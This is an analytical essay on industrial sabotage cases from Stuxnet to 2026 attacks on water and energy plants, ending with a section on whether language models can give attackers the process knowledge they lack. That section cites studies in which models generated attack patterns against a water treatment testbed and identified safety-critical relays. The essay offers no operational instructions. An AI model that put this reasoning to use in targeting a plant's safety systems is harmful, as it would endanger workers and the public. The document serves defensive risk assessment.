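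Stuxnet's modest damage may have been deliberate. Langner calls it a low-yield weapon, built to wear centrifuges out early and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. The older routine monitored the machines closely to avoid a sudden mass failure, which the engineers would soon have traced to its cause. The later version left the protection system alone, although the attackers already had code to interfere with it. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, similarly argued in a talk reported by The CyberWire (2019) that the attack worked mainly because operators stopped trusting their equipment and leaders stopped trusting their scientists. If these interpretations are right, the attackers understood the process well enough to cause more damage and chose not to.

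Stuxnet therefore shows how much a team had to know to damage a secret, one-of-a-kind plant repeatedly without its engineers noticing. Much of that knowledge was needed to keep the attack hidden. Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into concealment, and he expects imitators not to bother with it.

Langner also thinks that ordinary plants would be easier targets, because many use the same control products from a few vendors. An engineer who thoroughly understands one power plant's control system can apply most of that knowledge at another plant running the same version, and Langner suggests that low pay and shift work make such engineers easy to recruit. Green and colleagues found that process comprehension does not transfer between plants, but this conflicts with Langner's view less than it seems to, because he is describing knowledge of control products, which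 transfers more readily than knowledge of a particular site. His forecast that anyone would soon be able to assemble such attacks from packaged tools was speculation in 2013, and he admitted he did not know why nobody had tried yet.

### fast16: physics without a plant

Malware that drew on an understanding of physics existed before Stuxnet. In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a sabotage framework whose oldest parts seem to date from about 2005. It spreads through one organisation's Windows computers and alters the results of engineering simulations, but does not act on machinery. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* reports that SentinelOne named three candidate targets: programs for crash tests, structural analysis and modelling water flows.

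Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed that fast16 targets the crash-test program LS-DYNA and identified a second target, a similar program called AUTODYN. Engineers use both to simulate many things, including explosions. Symantec found that fast16 tampers only with full-scale simulations of a detonation, and only once the simulated material becomes as dense as uranium compressed by the explosives in a nuclear weapon. Symantec concludes that the target was almost certainly nuclear weapons research.

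The people who wrote such selective triggers had to know how a nuclear weapon compresses its core and which mathematical models of explosives a weapons designer would choose in these programs. They also had the equivalent of site knowledge, since fast16 contains separate rules for up to ten builds of the software, which suggests that they kept up with the target's updates for years. In at least one case they seem to have added rules for an older build after those for a newer one. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal and speculates that a user saw odd results, went back to the old version and then had the same problem there.

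The triggers probably also helped hide the tampering. An engineer who tested the program on a car crash would have got correct results and concluded that it was working properly.

Help Net Security writes that fast16 gave the weapon designers distorted results and no sign that anything was wrong. But Symantec's analysts say it is unclear how the users reacted, and that an expert might have noticed inconsistencies, because an altered output conflicts with others that depend on it. Neither account shows that fast16 delayed a weapons programme, though Symantec thinks it probably did.

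The fast16 case is weaker evidence for the bottleneck claim than its sophistication suggests. A simulation has no trip, no relief valve and no operator who can reopen an outlet, so corrupting one takes different skills from damaging a running plant. The case does show that by about 2005 at least one group, presumably a state, could put weapons physicists and programmers on the same project. That expertise is rare outside governments. Even Symantec had help understanding what it had found, and it thanked the Institute for Science and International Security, where Albright and colleagues had published their study of Stuxnet.

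### Triton: a shutdown with more than one explanation

In 2017 attackers used malware called Triton or Trisis to reach the safety controllers, the computers that run a plant's safety system, at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. According to The CyberWire's report of Slowik's talk, the attackers stole passwords from the business network, moved through the control network and installed hidden code that gave them lasting access to the safety controllers. They could then have modified the safety system as they wished, but the plant shut down automatically instead.

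Headlines called Triton malware that can kill, and it could certainly have done more harm than it did. Slowik wrote that such access would have let the attackers stop the plant at will or leave it unprotected in a dangerous state, among other things. He thought destruction was their most likely aim, but he inferred this from what the access made possible. The attack ended before anyone could see what change to the process, if any, the attackers intended.

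The shutdown has two obvious explanations. Triton's code may have contained a fault that made the safety controllers fail, and a failing safety system is designed to stop the plant. Or the attackers may have understood the controllers but not the plant, and changed something without foreseeing that it would shut the plant down. Slowik's summary, as The CyberWire reports it, is that Triton "caused target devices to fail by tripping safety systems". That fits a software fault somewhat better, because it describes devices failing, but it is too short to rule out the other explanation. The attackers may also have shut the plant down deliberately, though that would be an odd use of access they had worked so hard to get and hide.

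The two possible causes would leave different traces in the controllers' records. A software fault should appear as an error in the controllers themselves while temperatures and pressures in the plant were normal. A misjudged change should appear as an altered limit or a piece of safety logic that reacted to the process. Only a misjudged change would count as a failure of process comprehension. A software fault would mean that the attackers knew too little about the safety controller as a product, or had tested too little on one. Attackers with enough money can often solve that problem by buying the same equipment.

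Whichever explanation is right, Triton is not evidence that the attackers lacked the knowledge to damage the plant, because they never got far enough to use it. The case does prove that attackers can reach a safety system, which affects how much comprehension matters. In the tank example, an attacker who closes the outlet without understanding the process causes only a shutdown, because the trip acts. Without the trip, the same change could cause a spill. The safety system is a large part of why an attacker has to understand a plant at all, so attackers who don't understand it would be more likely to cause damage if they successfully interfered with that system.

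### Ukraine 2016: a blackout that may have been meant as a beginning

On the night of 17 December 2016, malware known as Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE switched off power at a substation and blacked out parts of Kyiv and the surrounding region. *Detection Engineering in Industrial Control Systems* (McFail, Hanna and Rebori-Carretero, 2021) attributes the attack to Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. The same group had caused a blackout in Ukraine a year earlier by operating the controls by hand. In 2016 the attackers put the knowledge of which equipment to address, and how, into software, but the utility restored power faster than it had in 2015.

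Slowik (2018), in *Anatomy of an attack*, examined previously unavailable logs and forensic data and found that the attack's direct effects were modest for malware with such capabilities. In a later reassessment, Dragos proposed that this was because the blackout was only the first step, and the real aim was physical destruction on the transmission network. This explanation rests on a part of the attack that had received little attention, an attempt to disable protective relays. These devices monitor a power line and disconnect it when the current becomes dangerous, so they protect the grid roughly as a trip protects a tank. On this interpretation, the attackers expected the utility's staff to restore power in a hurry and wanted the equipment to be unprotected when they did.

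Several facts support the view that the attackers aimed for physical destruction. Shutting down a relay adds little to a blackout that has already happened, so they must have wanted it to have a later effect. They wrote the tool for specific relays at this site, so they are unlikely to have built it for show. They also tried to leave the operators without their computers. In *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, a WIRED article that the Information Professionals Association reposted, Slowik says the choice and order of the tools suggested that the attackers wanted more than a blackout of a few hours.

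Dragos' own 2017 report, *CRASHOVERRIDE*, offers a rival view, that the attack may have been more of a proof of concept to try out what the software could do. A trial would explain why the attackers chose a single substation and accepted a short outage. The relay tool fits this view less well but doesn't refute it, since attackers testing a set of tools may well include all of them. Intended damage is only inferred from a step that never took effect. No Ukrainian equipment is known to have suffered lasting harm, and no document states what the attackers wanted.

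Dragos's interpretation, if correct, counts against the idea that ignorance of the process stopped the attackers. The plan it describes requires a sound grasp of how a grid protects itself and what utility staff do after a blackout. But the software failed. Slowik found that the relay tool mishandled network addresses because of a programming mistake, so its messages did not reach their intended destinations. The attempt to deny operators control of their systems also did not work as intended. A rehearsal on similar equipment should have exposed the addressing mistake, which makes this a failure of the testing phase in Assante and Lee's model.

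The mistake also leaves it unclear whether the attack would otherwise have caused damage. Even if the tool had worked, damage would have depended on the condition of the line and on what the staff checked before they restored power. Nobody knows whether the attackers understood the grid well enough to have judged those things correctly.

### Arguing from four cases

Three of the four cases involved industrial equipment, and one of those three probably ended in damage. If we generously assume that all three sets of attackers understood and controlled their targets, and that the cases are independent trials, then the estimated chance of damage for attackers with comprehension, which the first section called a, is one in three. With so few trials, an exact 95 per cent confidence interval for a runs from about 1 per cent to 91 per cent. We cannot estimate b, the chance for attackers without comprehension,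 because none of these cases clearly involves such attackers. The less skilled attacks of 2025 and 2026 would provide better evidence for b.

The people behind these operations are a further difficulty. One of them was Russian military intelligence, Langner and others attribute Stuxnet to the United States, and fast16 looks like the work of a government. States can afford to study a target for years, and they may do so whether or not it is strictly necessary. With q again standing for the share of attackers with control who comprehend the process, the share of damaging attacks that come from such attackers is

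P(comprehension | damage) = q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × b)

Suppose that nine in ten state attackers study their target thoroughly. If understanding the plant didn't affect an attacker's chance of causing damage, nine in ten damaging attacks would still come from attackers who understood it. If understanding were indispensable, all of them would. We can't tell from Stuxnet alone whether the true share is 90 per cent or 100. Its developers knew Natanz very well, but a team that knew less about the plant might have broken centrifuges too.

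Whether a case counts as a success or a failure often depends on what the analyst thinks the attackers wanted. Albright and colleagues write that Stuxnet failed if its goal was to destroy all the centrifuges, but may have succeeded if the goal was to break some of them quietly. The Ukrainian attack succeeded in causing a blackout but failed as sabotage. Dragos argues that Stuxnet, the Ukrainian attack and Triton were all attempts to undermine the integrity of a process for an effect far beyond a stoppage. This is plausible, but the agreement between the Ukrainian and Triton cases is not independent confirmation, because the same company, and largely the same analyst, inferred the motive in both.

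Undiscovered attempts are the hardest problem, because conspicuous attacks are more likely to be detected. Somebody submitted the oldest Stuxnet sample to a malware-scanning service in 2007, and the security industry took about six years to recognise it. Langner doubts that anyone would have found it without the later, more conspicuous version. McDonald and colleagues say that other versions existed that nobody has recovered. Nobody published an analysis of fast16 for about two decades.

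Unreported attacks could shift the conclusion in either direction. Undetected successes, in which the owner blamed worn bearings or a bad batch of parts, would mostly be the work of attackers who understood the plant, so counting them would make comprehension look more powerful. Undetected failures by skilled teams would make it look less powerful. There may also be many intruders who sent a command, saw the process correct itself and left, while the operators recorded a glitch. Those cases would be the best evidence for the bottleneck claim, but they are also the least likely to be reported. Dragos investigates some unexplained faults, but most owners whose pump works after a restart do not call an investigator.

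## Can attackers do damage without understanding the process?

Some clumsy attacks have effects too visible to be mistaken for a glitch, such as a burst pipe or dry taps. Several have come to light in Denmark, Poland and the United States since late 2024, and they are the best evidence so far about intruders who probably did not study the plant first. Two Israeli cases are also relevant: an attack that destroyed industrial machinery, and malware that could not have harmed anything.

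| Case | Most serious confirmed effect | Step on the four-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| Danish waterworks, December 2024 | A pipe burst and households lost their water for hours | Damaged equipment |
| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | The grid operator lost contact with the farms, which kept generating | Nuisance |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | A steam turbine shut down for a short time | Interrupted service |
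| US waterworks, July 2026 | Pressure loss, boil-water notices and some flooding | Interrupted service, possibly damaged equipment |
| Israeli food plant, reported in 2026 | Refrigeration compressors destroyed | Damaged equipment |
| ZionSiphon, reported in 2026 | None | None |

### A burst pipe in Denmark

*The cyber threat against the Danish water sector* (2025), by the Danish Centre for Cyber Security (CFCS), describes an attack on the Tureby Alkestrup Waterworks, which supplies several villages near Køge, south of Copenhagen. A pro-Russian group got into the control system and changed the water pressure. First the pressure fell, and about 450 households briefly lost their supply. Later it rose and a pipe burst, which left about 50 households without water for several hours. According to the waterworks' account in Insurance Journal (2025), the first outage lasted one hour and the second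 about seven. Euronews (2025) reports at least three burst pipes, but CFCS and the waterworks both report one.

There is no public sign that the attackers had studied the plant. CFCS thinks they picked it because its security was weak, and says hackers can sometimes launch simple destructive attacks on poorly protected systems with little preparation. The head of the waterworks blamed a switch to cheaper cybersecurity. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Russia is responsible for destructive and disruptive cyber-attacks against Denmark* (December 2025) identified the group as Z-Pentest and linked it to the Russian state, so the group may conceivably have had expert help. But the pressure first dropped and then climbed, which looks more like somebody trying out the controls.

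Whether or not these attackers understood the process, comprehension does not appear to be a bottleneck, at least for small damage at a small plant. If they did not understand it, damage does not require comprehension. If they did, they understood only that pumps push water and that pipes can take only so much. Most adults know this, and a requirement that nearly everybody meets cannot be a bottleneck.

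The attackers could not have counted on this result, though. Whether a pipe bursts depends on its age, its material and the ground around it, and a utility may not know which of its own pipes is weakest. Køge is therefore consistent with Assante and Lee's claim about "reliable or predictable" destruction. But reliability matters only to an attacker who needs a particular effect. CFCS expects attackers of this kind to care less about the physical impact than about the attention it attracts, and a single burst pipe attracted a lot of attention.

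### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large heat and power plant in Poland. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, investigated the attacks and compares them to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

At the farms, the attackers ruined the devices that connect each site to the grid operator. The operator could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but they kept generating power. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, though losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

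On a strict reading of the four-step scale, this could count as damaged equipment, since someone had to repair or replace the devices. But the harm did not come through the process. The attackers corrupted or deleted the devices' software, so they needed to understand the products but not the wind turbines. Many farms used the same few products, which let the attackers automate part of the work. The claim that process comprehension is a bottleneck is best read as covering only damage that the process itself inflicts, since hackers can ruin a computer without understanding the process it controls.

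The large heat and power plant serves almost half a million customers. Intruders were active in its network from March to July 2025 and were particularly interested in its industrial automation. Late in the year, an attacker tried to wipe the plant's computers, but security software blocked the attempt. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind the earlier intrusion and the wiping attempt. If they were, they had months to learn about the process but then chose an attack that didn't require that knowledge.

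In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* described another target, a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The investigation had taken more than three months. Attackers explored the plant's network for about a week. On the same morning as the other attacks, they stopped several of its controllers and locked the staff out of them. A steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water shut down. Operators began restoring the controllers from backups while the intruder was still in the network, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

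The plant's owner first blamed contractors, who were doing maintenance at the time, and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it already knew about the other attacks. Without those, the stoppage would probably have been another unexplained fault that no statistics recorded.

To stop the turbine, the attackers had to find the controllers and know how to halt those models, but they did not need to know what the turbine could withstand. Even after a week, they failed to connect to some of the motor drives, which CERT Polska thinks was most likely because of gaps in their reconnaissance. Those gaps made little difference to an attacker who only wanted to stop the plant.

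It is unclear whether the attackers wanted more than an outage. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls the campaign the first against Poland's energy sector with a purely destructive objective. By that standard, a short outage is a failure, and ignorance of the process might explain it. But a halted controller no longer runs the program an attacker could use to steer the process towards damage, so attackers who halt the controllers have either settled for an outage or do not know how to cause anything worse. They are unlikely to have lacked time or money, since both main suspects are capable groups. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blames a cluster of hackers linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos, with moderate confidence, blame a different cluster.

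It is similarly unclear why a spring 2025 attack on a Swedish thermal power plant failed. Sweden's minister for civil defence credited the plant's built-in protection. That could mean that a firewall kept the attackers out, or that they got in but an automatic safety shutdown prevented damage. The second would support the claim that process comprehension is the bottleneck.

### Locked out of the waterworks

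On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers targeted at least 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota (Akoto 2026, *Iranian hackers and America's Achilles heel on water*) but hardly interfered with the physical process. They reached controllers that the utilities had connected directly to the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords, so staff could no longer monitor or command them. The utilities shut down the control computers and sent people out to run the equipment by hand. Officials said the water remained safe to drink.

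Within days, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency had reports from at least seven states, including reports of lost pressure and flooding (Turan, 2026, *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*). CISA later said that more than 100 systems were targeted in July (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*). Some utilities told customers to boil their water, a sensible precaution because untreated groundwater can seep into pipes that have lost pressure, according to an FBI warning summarised in Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). The US government has not attributed the July attacks to anyone, but officials suspect Iran, and two groups linked to it have claimed the Minnesota attack.

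On the scale, most of this counts as nuisance, and the boil-water notices and lost pressure count as interrupted service. The flooding may belong a step higher, but it is unclear from the published accounts what flooded or whether anything broke. Those accounts include no reports of illness.

The attackers did not need to know whether a controller ran a well pump or a storage tank. They took control away from the staff, and what happened next depended on each system's equipment. At most sites this was harmless, partly because the staff understood their plants well enough to run them without the computers. After ransomware reached the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, in March 2026, operators ran it manually for about 16 hours, and the city says the water stayed safe throughout. A utility that had dismissed the people who knew how to do this would have fared worse.

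Mondaq also describes a CISA advisory on related attacks by Iranian-affiliated groups, who altered control programs and disabled shutdown and alarm functions without the operators' knowledge. Disabling the shutdowns is more dangerous than a lockout because they would otherwise catch most mistakes by an intruder who doesn't understand the process.

### The refrigeration compressors

The case in which the victim lost the most machinery suggests a different answer. The security company Profero investigated attacks on Israeli industry by Cyber Isnaad Front, a persona that it says the Iranian state directs. Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky, summarises the findings in *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026). At a food producer, the intruders reprogrammed the controllers of a carbon dioxide refrigeration system, destroying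 compressors and releasing the gas into the air. Engineers could not get identical replacements, so they had to rework much of the system and refill it, which took most of a week. In another incident, the attackers changed settings in a way that would have spoiled the stored food if employees had not noticed.

Kaspersky infers from the result that the attackers had considerable understanding of how modern refrigeration systems work and where their safety is weak. It describes several changes that all pushed the system towards the same failure, and an attacker who didn't understand the process is unlikely to have hit on that combination. Luck is still possible, because an intruder who tampers with enough settings may break something by accident. Cyber Isnaad Front also erased at least one controller's whole configuration, which suggests that it was willing to cause damage indiscriminately.

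The knowledge involved is mostly general, and the attackers do not seem to have needed any secret about this particular food producer. Carbon dioxide refrigeration follows the same principles in a food factory as in a supermarket. Technicians who install and repair these systems learn what ruins a compressor, because preventing it is a large part of their job. A controller built only for refrigeration probably also labels its functions, much as an operator screen does.

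If that is right, claims about the need for site knowledge should be narrower. Green and colleagues and Krotofil and colleagues, who stressed how much plants differ, were considering processes that engineers assemble for one site. A manufacturer of refrigeration equipment builds the design decisions into the product and sells much the same system to many customers. Somebody who understands the product already has much of what would otherwise be site knowledge, which fits Langner's prediction about ordinary plants.

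The intruders may have known more about the site than the public record shows. Kaspersky does not say how long they had been in the food producer's network, and they may have spent that time reading its drawings. They could also have recruited a technician who had worked there, or used the incident in which staff noticed the changes as practice. One investigation of one attacker is not enough to rule these possibilities out.

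### A draft that deleted itself

Help Net Security contrasts the food plant with ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, and concludes that domain knowledge is "the whole distance between those outcomes". The security company Darktrace's findings on ZionSiphon, as Kaspersky reports them, do not support this conclusion.

ZionSiphon first checks whether it is running in Israel and on a computer that belongs to a water plant. A programming mistake makes the country check fail every time, so the malware deletes itself before it does anything. A programmer could make or fix this mistake regardless of how much they knew about desalination.

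The malware was meant to raise chlorine levels, flow and pressure. According to Darktrace, the code for this looks for any of several configuration files, adds the same fixed block of text to the first one it finds, and stops. The malware's support for one industrial communication protocol works only partly, and its support for two others is incomplete. Using the same text for every plant suggests that the developers knew nothing about any particular plant, and perhaps did not know that this would matter. But the text could also be a placeholder, which is at least as likely because Darktrace considers the malware an early draft.

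Even if the country check were repaired, it is unclear what the malware would achieve. Darktrace thinks it could cause significant damage. That would require a plant's software to read the added text as an instruction, its controllers to accept the new values, and its alarms, dosing limits and staff all to fail to stop the change. The published analysis does not show that any real plant would behave this way.

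ZionSiphon therefore gives no information about P(damage | control), because it never controlled anything. It failed at an earlier factor in the product, as the relay tool in Kyiv did. The comparison with the food plant is also uneven, because intruders working inside a plant's system can look at the screen, try something and adjust, while malware that acts alone must have all the necessary knowledge written into it in advance. The people who failed with ZionSiphon might therefore have succeeded by hand.

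### Timid, lazy or clumsy

Kaspersky calls the second quarter of 2026 unprecedented for the number of publications on targeted attacks against control systems. It describes many of the attempts as "either timid, lazy, or clumsy", in contrast to fast16, whose developers two decades earlier came close to Stuxnet's in their grasp of the subject. Kaspersky expects AI tools to soon make up the difference between today's mass attackers and those older specialists, but the only AI-assisted attempt to reach a control system in its review, at a water utility in Mexico, failed.

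The three adjectives describe different shortcomings. A timid attacker may know how to do damage and decide against it, a lazy one does not bother to find out how, and only a clumsy one lacks ability. Even then, the missing skill may be programming rather than process knowledge, as with ZionSiphon. Help Net Security treats all three as ignorance of the machinery when it uses the phrase to support the view that a lack of know-how holds attackers back.

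Kaspersky ICS CERT's companion review, *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026), also says that the organisations that suffered most were those that neglected the security of their automation, mostly for economic reasons. Small waterworks with modest budgets are the standard example. The review reports that in 2023 a coalition of US states and water associations persuaded a federal appeals court to block mandatory cybersecurity audits of water utilities. If attackers mostly go where access is easy, the published cases over-represent small plants with few layers of protection, where understanding the process matters least.

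### What the yearly counts include

Waterfall Security Solutions, an Israeli security vendor, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. That is few compared with the number of factories in the world, which seems to fit the idea that something other than access holds attackers back.

TechTarget reports the total of 57 attacks without separating those that changed a process from precautionary shutdowns, in which the owner stops a healthy plant because its computers can no longer be trusted. Only attacks that changed a process bear on whether process comprehension is a bottleneck. There would be seven of these if 50 of the 57 were precautionary shutdowns, and 47 if ten were.

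Kaspersky's companion review has several cases of this sort from 2026. The Italian jewellery maker Unoaerre emptied its factory as a precaution while specialists isolated its systems from an intruder demanding a ransom. In Australia, a cyberattack on Mackay Sugar stopped harvesting and milling on 10 June, and all three of its mills were working again only by 26 June. Its investigators found unauthorised access to its ordinary computer systems. The company's customers and growers lost far more working time than anyone affected by the Polish or Minnesotan attacks. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the intruders understood the milling process.

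Kaspersky counted 163 incidents that victims confirmed in the second quarter of 2026. The total includes ransomware and data theft at manufacturers as well as attacks on control systems, so it doesn't measure physical consequences either. Waterfall and Kaspersky both sell security products, so they benefit when the totals look alarming. Counts that depend on disclosure also miss unreported attacks.

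None of these totals gives b, the chance that attackers who have control but no comprehension will cause damage. Køge shows only that b is above zero. The American campaign comes closest to a repeated trial, because the attackers did much the same thing at about a hundred waterworks. If the flooding damaged equipment at one of them, b for that method and kind of plant would be about 1 per cent, and if it did so at ten, about 10 per cent. Both figures would be higher if some of the attempts failed before the attackers gained control.

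Comparing either figure with the earlier estimate of a would be unfair, because that estimate came from attacks on Natanz, a national grid and a petrochemical plant. Measuring a − b would require both kinds of attacker to target the same plant.

### Which claim is left

Attackers can do physical damage without understanding the process, as the attack that damaged a pipe in Denmark shows. Such understanding may still be necessary to cause severe harm at a well-protected plant. None of these attacks is known to have injured anyone, and the only one that destroyed several expensive machines is also the only one that shows expertise. But a handful of cases cannot establish that severe harm requires process understanding, particularly now that some attackers disable alarms and shutdown functions.

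The claim that process comprehension is the usual obstacle has also become weaker. Security software stopped the attack on the large Polish plant, and a coding error disabled ZionSiphon. The American attackers locked people out and, as far as anyone has reported, did not try to manipulate the process. They may have tried nothing more ambitious because they did not know how, but that is as hard to check as the suggestion that Havex's operators preferred espionage.

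The odds claim fits all of these cases if comprehension means understanding the kind of machine as well as the individual site. How much site knowledge an attacker also needs depends on how unusual the plant is and how many protections it has. The owner of a chemical works designed for one location can still expect an intruder to need to study it for a long time before causing a planned effect. The owner of a standard refrigeration system should assume that any competent refrigeration technician already knows most of what an intruder needs.

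## Can a language model supply the missing knowledge?

Few hackers are refrigeration technicians, but technicians learn much of their trade from manuals and textbooks, and language models have been trained on many of these. An intruder who has never seen a compressor can now ask a model how one works and what conditions it can withstand. People disagree about how much this helps an intruder damage a real plant, partly because they have different kinds of knowledge in mind.

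### Who expects what

Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), predicted that machine learning would "make the good attackers better, but not improve the operations of less sophisticated attackers". They had in mind a computer model of the target plant, trained on the plant's own recorded data, on which attackers could rehearse. Attackers would have to steal the data and train the model, then still write code for the vendors' proprietary protocols and plant it in the right places on the network. Anyone who can do all that can already attack an industrial system. Cary and Cebul even expected machine learning to raise the skill an attack requires.

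Two years later ChatGPT appeared. Chatbot users don't have to train a model, and the chatbot can write some of the code, so two of the obstacles in the CSET paper are smaller than they were in 2020.

Other observers think the gap between ordinary attackers and specialists is closing. According to Help Net Security, Kaspersky says industrial firms ask public models about their control-system problems, and it expects the knowledge that builds up there to be used against them. That risk depends on whether providers train their models on what customers type. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research company Gartner, points to public sources instead. She told TechTarget that AI can take in publicly available technical drawings and process manuals, so hacktivists "or anyone determined enough" can learn about a plant's control loops.

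Dragos investigated a real intrusion carried out with AI and found that AI had sped up the work but had not produced new industrial techniques. It describes the present as an era of "adversaries using AI to accelerate OT attacks".

These expectations concern different terms of the formula for P(damage | control). In that formula, *q* is the share of attackers with control who comprehend the process, *a* is their chance of causing damage, and *b* is the chance for attackers with control who don't comprehend it. Cary and Cebul expect *a* to rise. Thielemann and Kaspersky in effect expect *q* to rise, because a model would give attackers the comprehension they lack. Dragos's finding mostly concerns the earlier factors, access and control.

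Suppose, for illustration, that q is 5 per cent, a is 20 per cent and b is 1 per cent, so that an attacker with control has about a 2 per cent chance of causing damage. If AI doubled a, that chance would rise to about 3 per cent. If AI instead raised q to 50 per cent, it would rise to more than 10 per cent. As long as few attackers understand the process, AI would therefore increase the risk far more by teaching it to those who don't than by helping those who already do.

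Dividing process comprehension into four parts makes these expectations easier to judge, because a model could be strong in one part and useless in another.

| Part | At the water tank |
|---|---|
| General engineering knowledge | A tank overflows if more water goes in than comes out, and engineers fit a trip to prevent that |
| Reading the plant's documents | The control program and the drawings together show which tag is the level and what the trip stops |
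| Recognising which asset matters | Of everything on the site, the switch at the rim decides whether a mistake ends in a shutdown or a spill |
| Facts that nobody wrote down | The switch has been sticking since the winter, and only the night operator knows |

### General engineering knowledge

Language models are strong on this kind of knowledge. *IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 43,282 questions about seven industries, including electric power, chemicals and petroleum. A language model wrote the questions from textbooks, industry standards and research papers. Specialists from companies in each industry helped design the question templates, and the team removed about a tenth of the questions after automatic and manual checks. The model being tested must give a fact or an explanation for some questions, combine several facts for others, and write a solution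 to an engineering problem for the rest, such as finding the cause of a fault or predicting its consequences. Predicting consequences is also the core of hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what could go wrong in a plant and what would follow.

The models had to answer from memory. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, scored 0.83 out of 1 overall, with 0.81 on chemicals, 0.81 on petroleum and 0.88 on power. GPT-5, a year older, scored 0.77, and the weakest, a very small model, scored 0.40. The main results compare models with each other and not with engineers, so it is hard to say whether 0.83 is better or worse than a competent graduate would score, though it is surely better than most hackers would.

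Every model was weak on exact numbers. On single-choice questions, the models averaged 0.54 when they had to give a specific value from the source, and at least 0.64 on every type of question that tested comprehension or reasoning. This would limit somebody who relied on a model's memory for the tolerance of a particular machine, but it matters less to somebody who has the manual. The most important numbers at a plant are the site's own, which no textbook contains.

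The scores also depend heavily on how strictly one grades. Wang and colleagues rewrote some of the comprehension questions so that ten of the models had to answer in their own words. With partial credit, the average was about 0.57. When an answer counted only if it covered every key point and contradicted none, the average fell to 0.14 with one automatic grader and 0.29 with another. An attacker needs complete answers to plan a precise effect, but can do a lot with partial answers if any damage will do.

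The team deliberately excluded site knowledge. Reviewers removed 745 questions that only someone who had read the source document could answer, because such questions test lookup rather than knowledge. A high score on the benchmark is therefore evidence only about the first row of the table.

The models did worse on knowledge specific to one vendor or one formal standard. Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) built *CyberCertBench* from multiple-choice questions in professional certification exams on computer and industrial security. They used the typical pass mark, 80 per cent, as a human baseline. Many of the best models passed the general questions about industrial security. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 81 per cent, passed the questions on IEC 62443, the international series of standards for securing control systems, and no model scored above 62.4 per cent on configuring one vendor's security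 products.

The IEC 62443 result rests on 53 questions with a pass mark of 43, so a single answer can decide whether a model passes, and which model passed is weak evidence of a difference between them. The pass mark represents a minimally competent professional, not an expert. The strongest models in the comparison, such as GPT-5, date from 2025 or earlier. The exams test knowledge of how to protect a control system, not of how a distillation column behaves.

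Keppler and colleagues suspect that the models scored poorly because their training data contains few proprietary manuals and formal standards. This explanation may matter more than the scores. If it is right, the models lacked the documents, not the ability to use them, and an intruder could supply the documents. Citing a market report, Cary and Cebul write that ten companies held 67 per cent of the world factory automation market in 2019, so the manuals of a few vendors would cover a large share of the equipment in use.

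### Reading a plant's documents

Neither benchmark tests whether a model can read a piping drawing, because Wang and colleagues removed the images and tables from their source documents, and Keppler and colleagues dropped the questions that referred to images. These drawings are one of the best sources on a plant, since they show parts such as check valves that are easy to miss in the control program.

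Ahmed (2025), in *AttackLLM*, gave models something closer to what an intruder with stolen files would have. The target was a small working water treatment plant at a university in Singapore, which many researchers use as a testbed. One AI agent studied the historian's records, which hold a reading from every sensor and actuator each second, and another studied the design documents. Each worked out rules that hold whenever the plant runs normally. For the hilltop tank, one such rule would be that the level rises only while more water comes in than goes out. A third agent checked the rules against the records, and the first two then used them to propose attack patterns, or ways to push the plant into an abnormal state. The study used Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old models.

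The models produced 159 patterns for the whole plant, and Ahmed counts 120 of them as valid. Human experts who knew the testbed had designed 36. For the first of the plant's six stages, the models reproduced nine of the ten human patterns and added 20 others.

Ahmed concludes that the models surpassed the human experts in quality and quantity. The models clearly produced more, but the evidence that their work was better is weak. Ahmed checked the models' work by comparing the rules with the design specifications, the patterns with those of the human experts, and the two models with each other. None of these checks involved running a pattern on the testbed. The human experts had operated the plant for five days, and the public data set contains recordings of their attacks. The experts also had no particular reason to produce as many patterns as possible, which language models do easily.

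The nine reproduced patterns are also hard to interpret because the answers may have been in the models' training data. The testbed's data and the experts' attacks had been public for years, and many papers use them. A plant that nobody has written about would be a fairer test. An "abnormal state" is a weak criterion too, since a tank that sets off its high-level alarm is in an abnormal state even if nothing has been damaged.

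The study shows that models available in early 2025 could turn good documents and clean data into plausible hypotheses about how a plant works. A model that can match tags to equipment in minutes, even roughly, saves an attacker a lot of time if the documents are accurate.

### Recognising which asset matters

An intruder on an unfamiliar network has to work out which of hundreds of devices are worth attention. Models seem to be good at this. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which a model given no engineering documents identified a protective relay as critical for safety.

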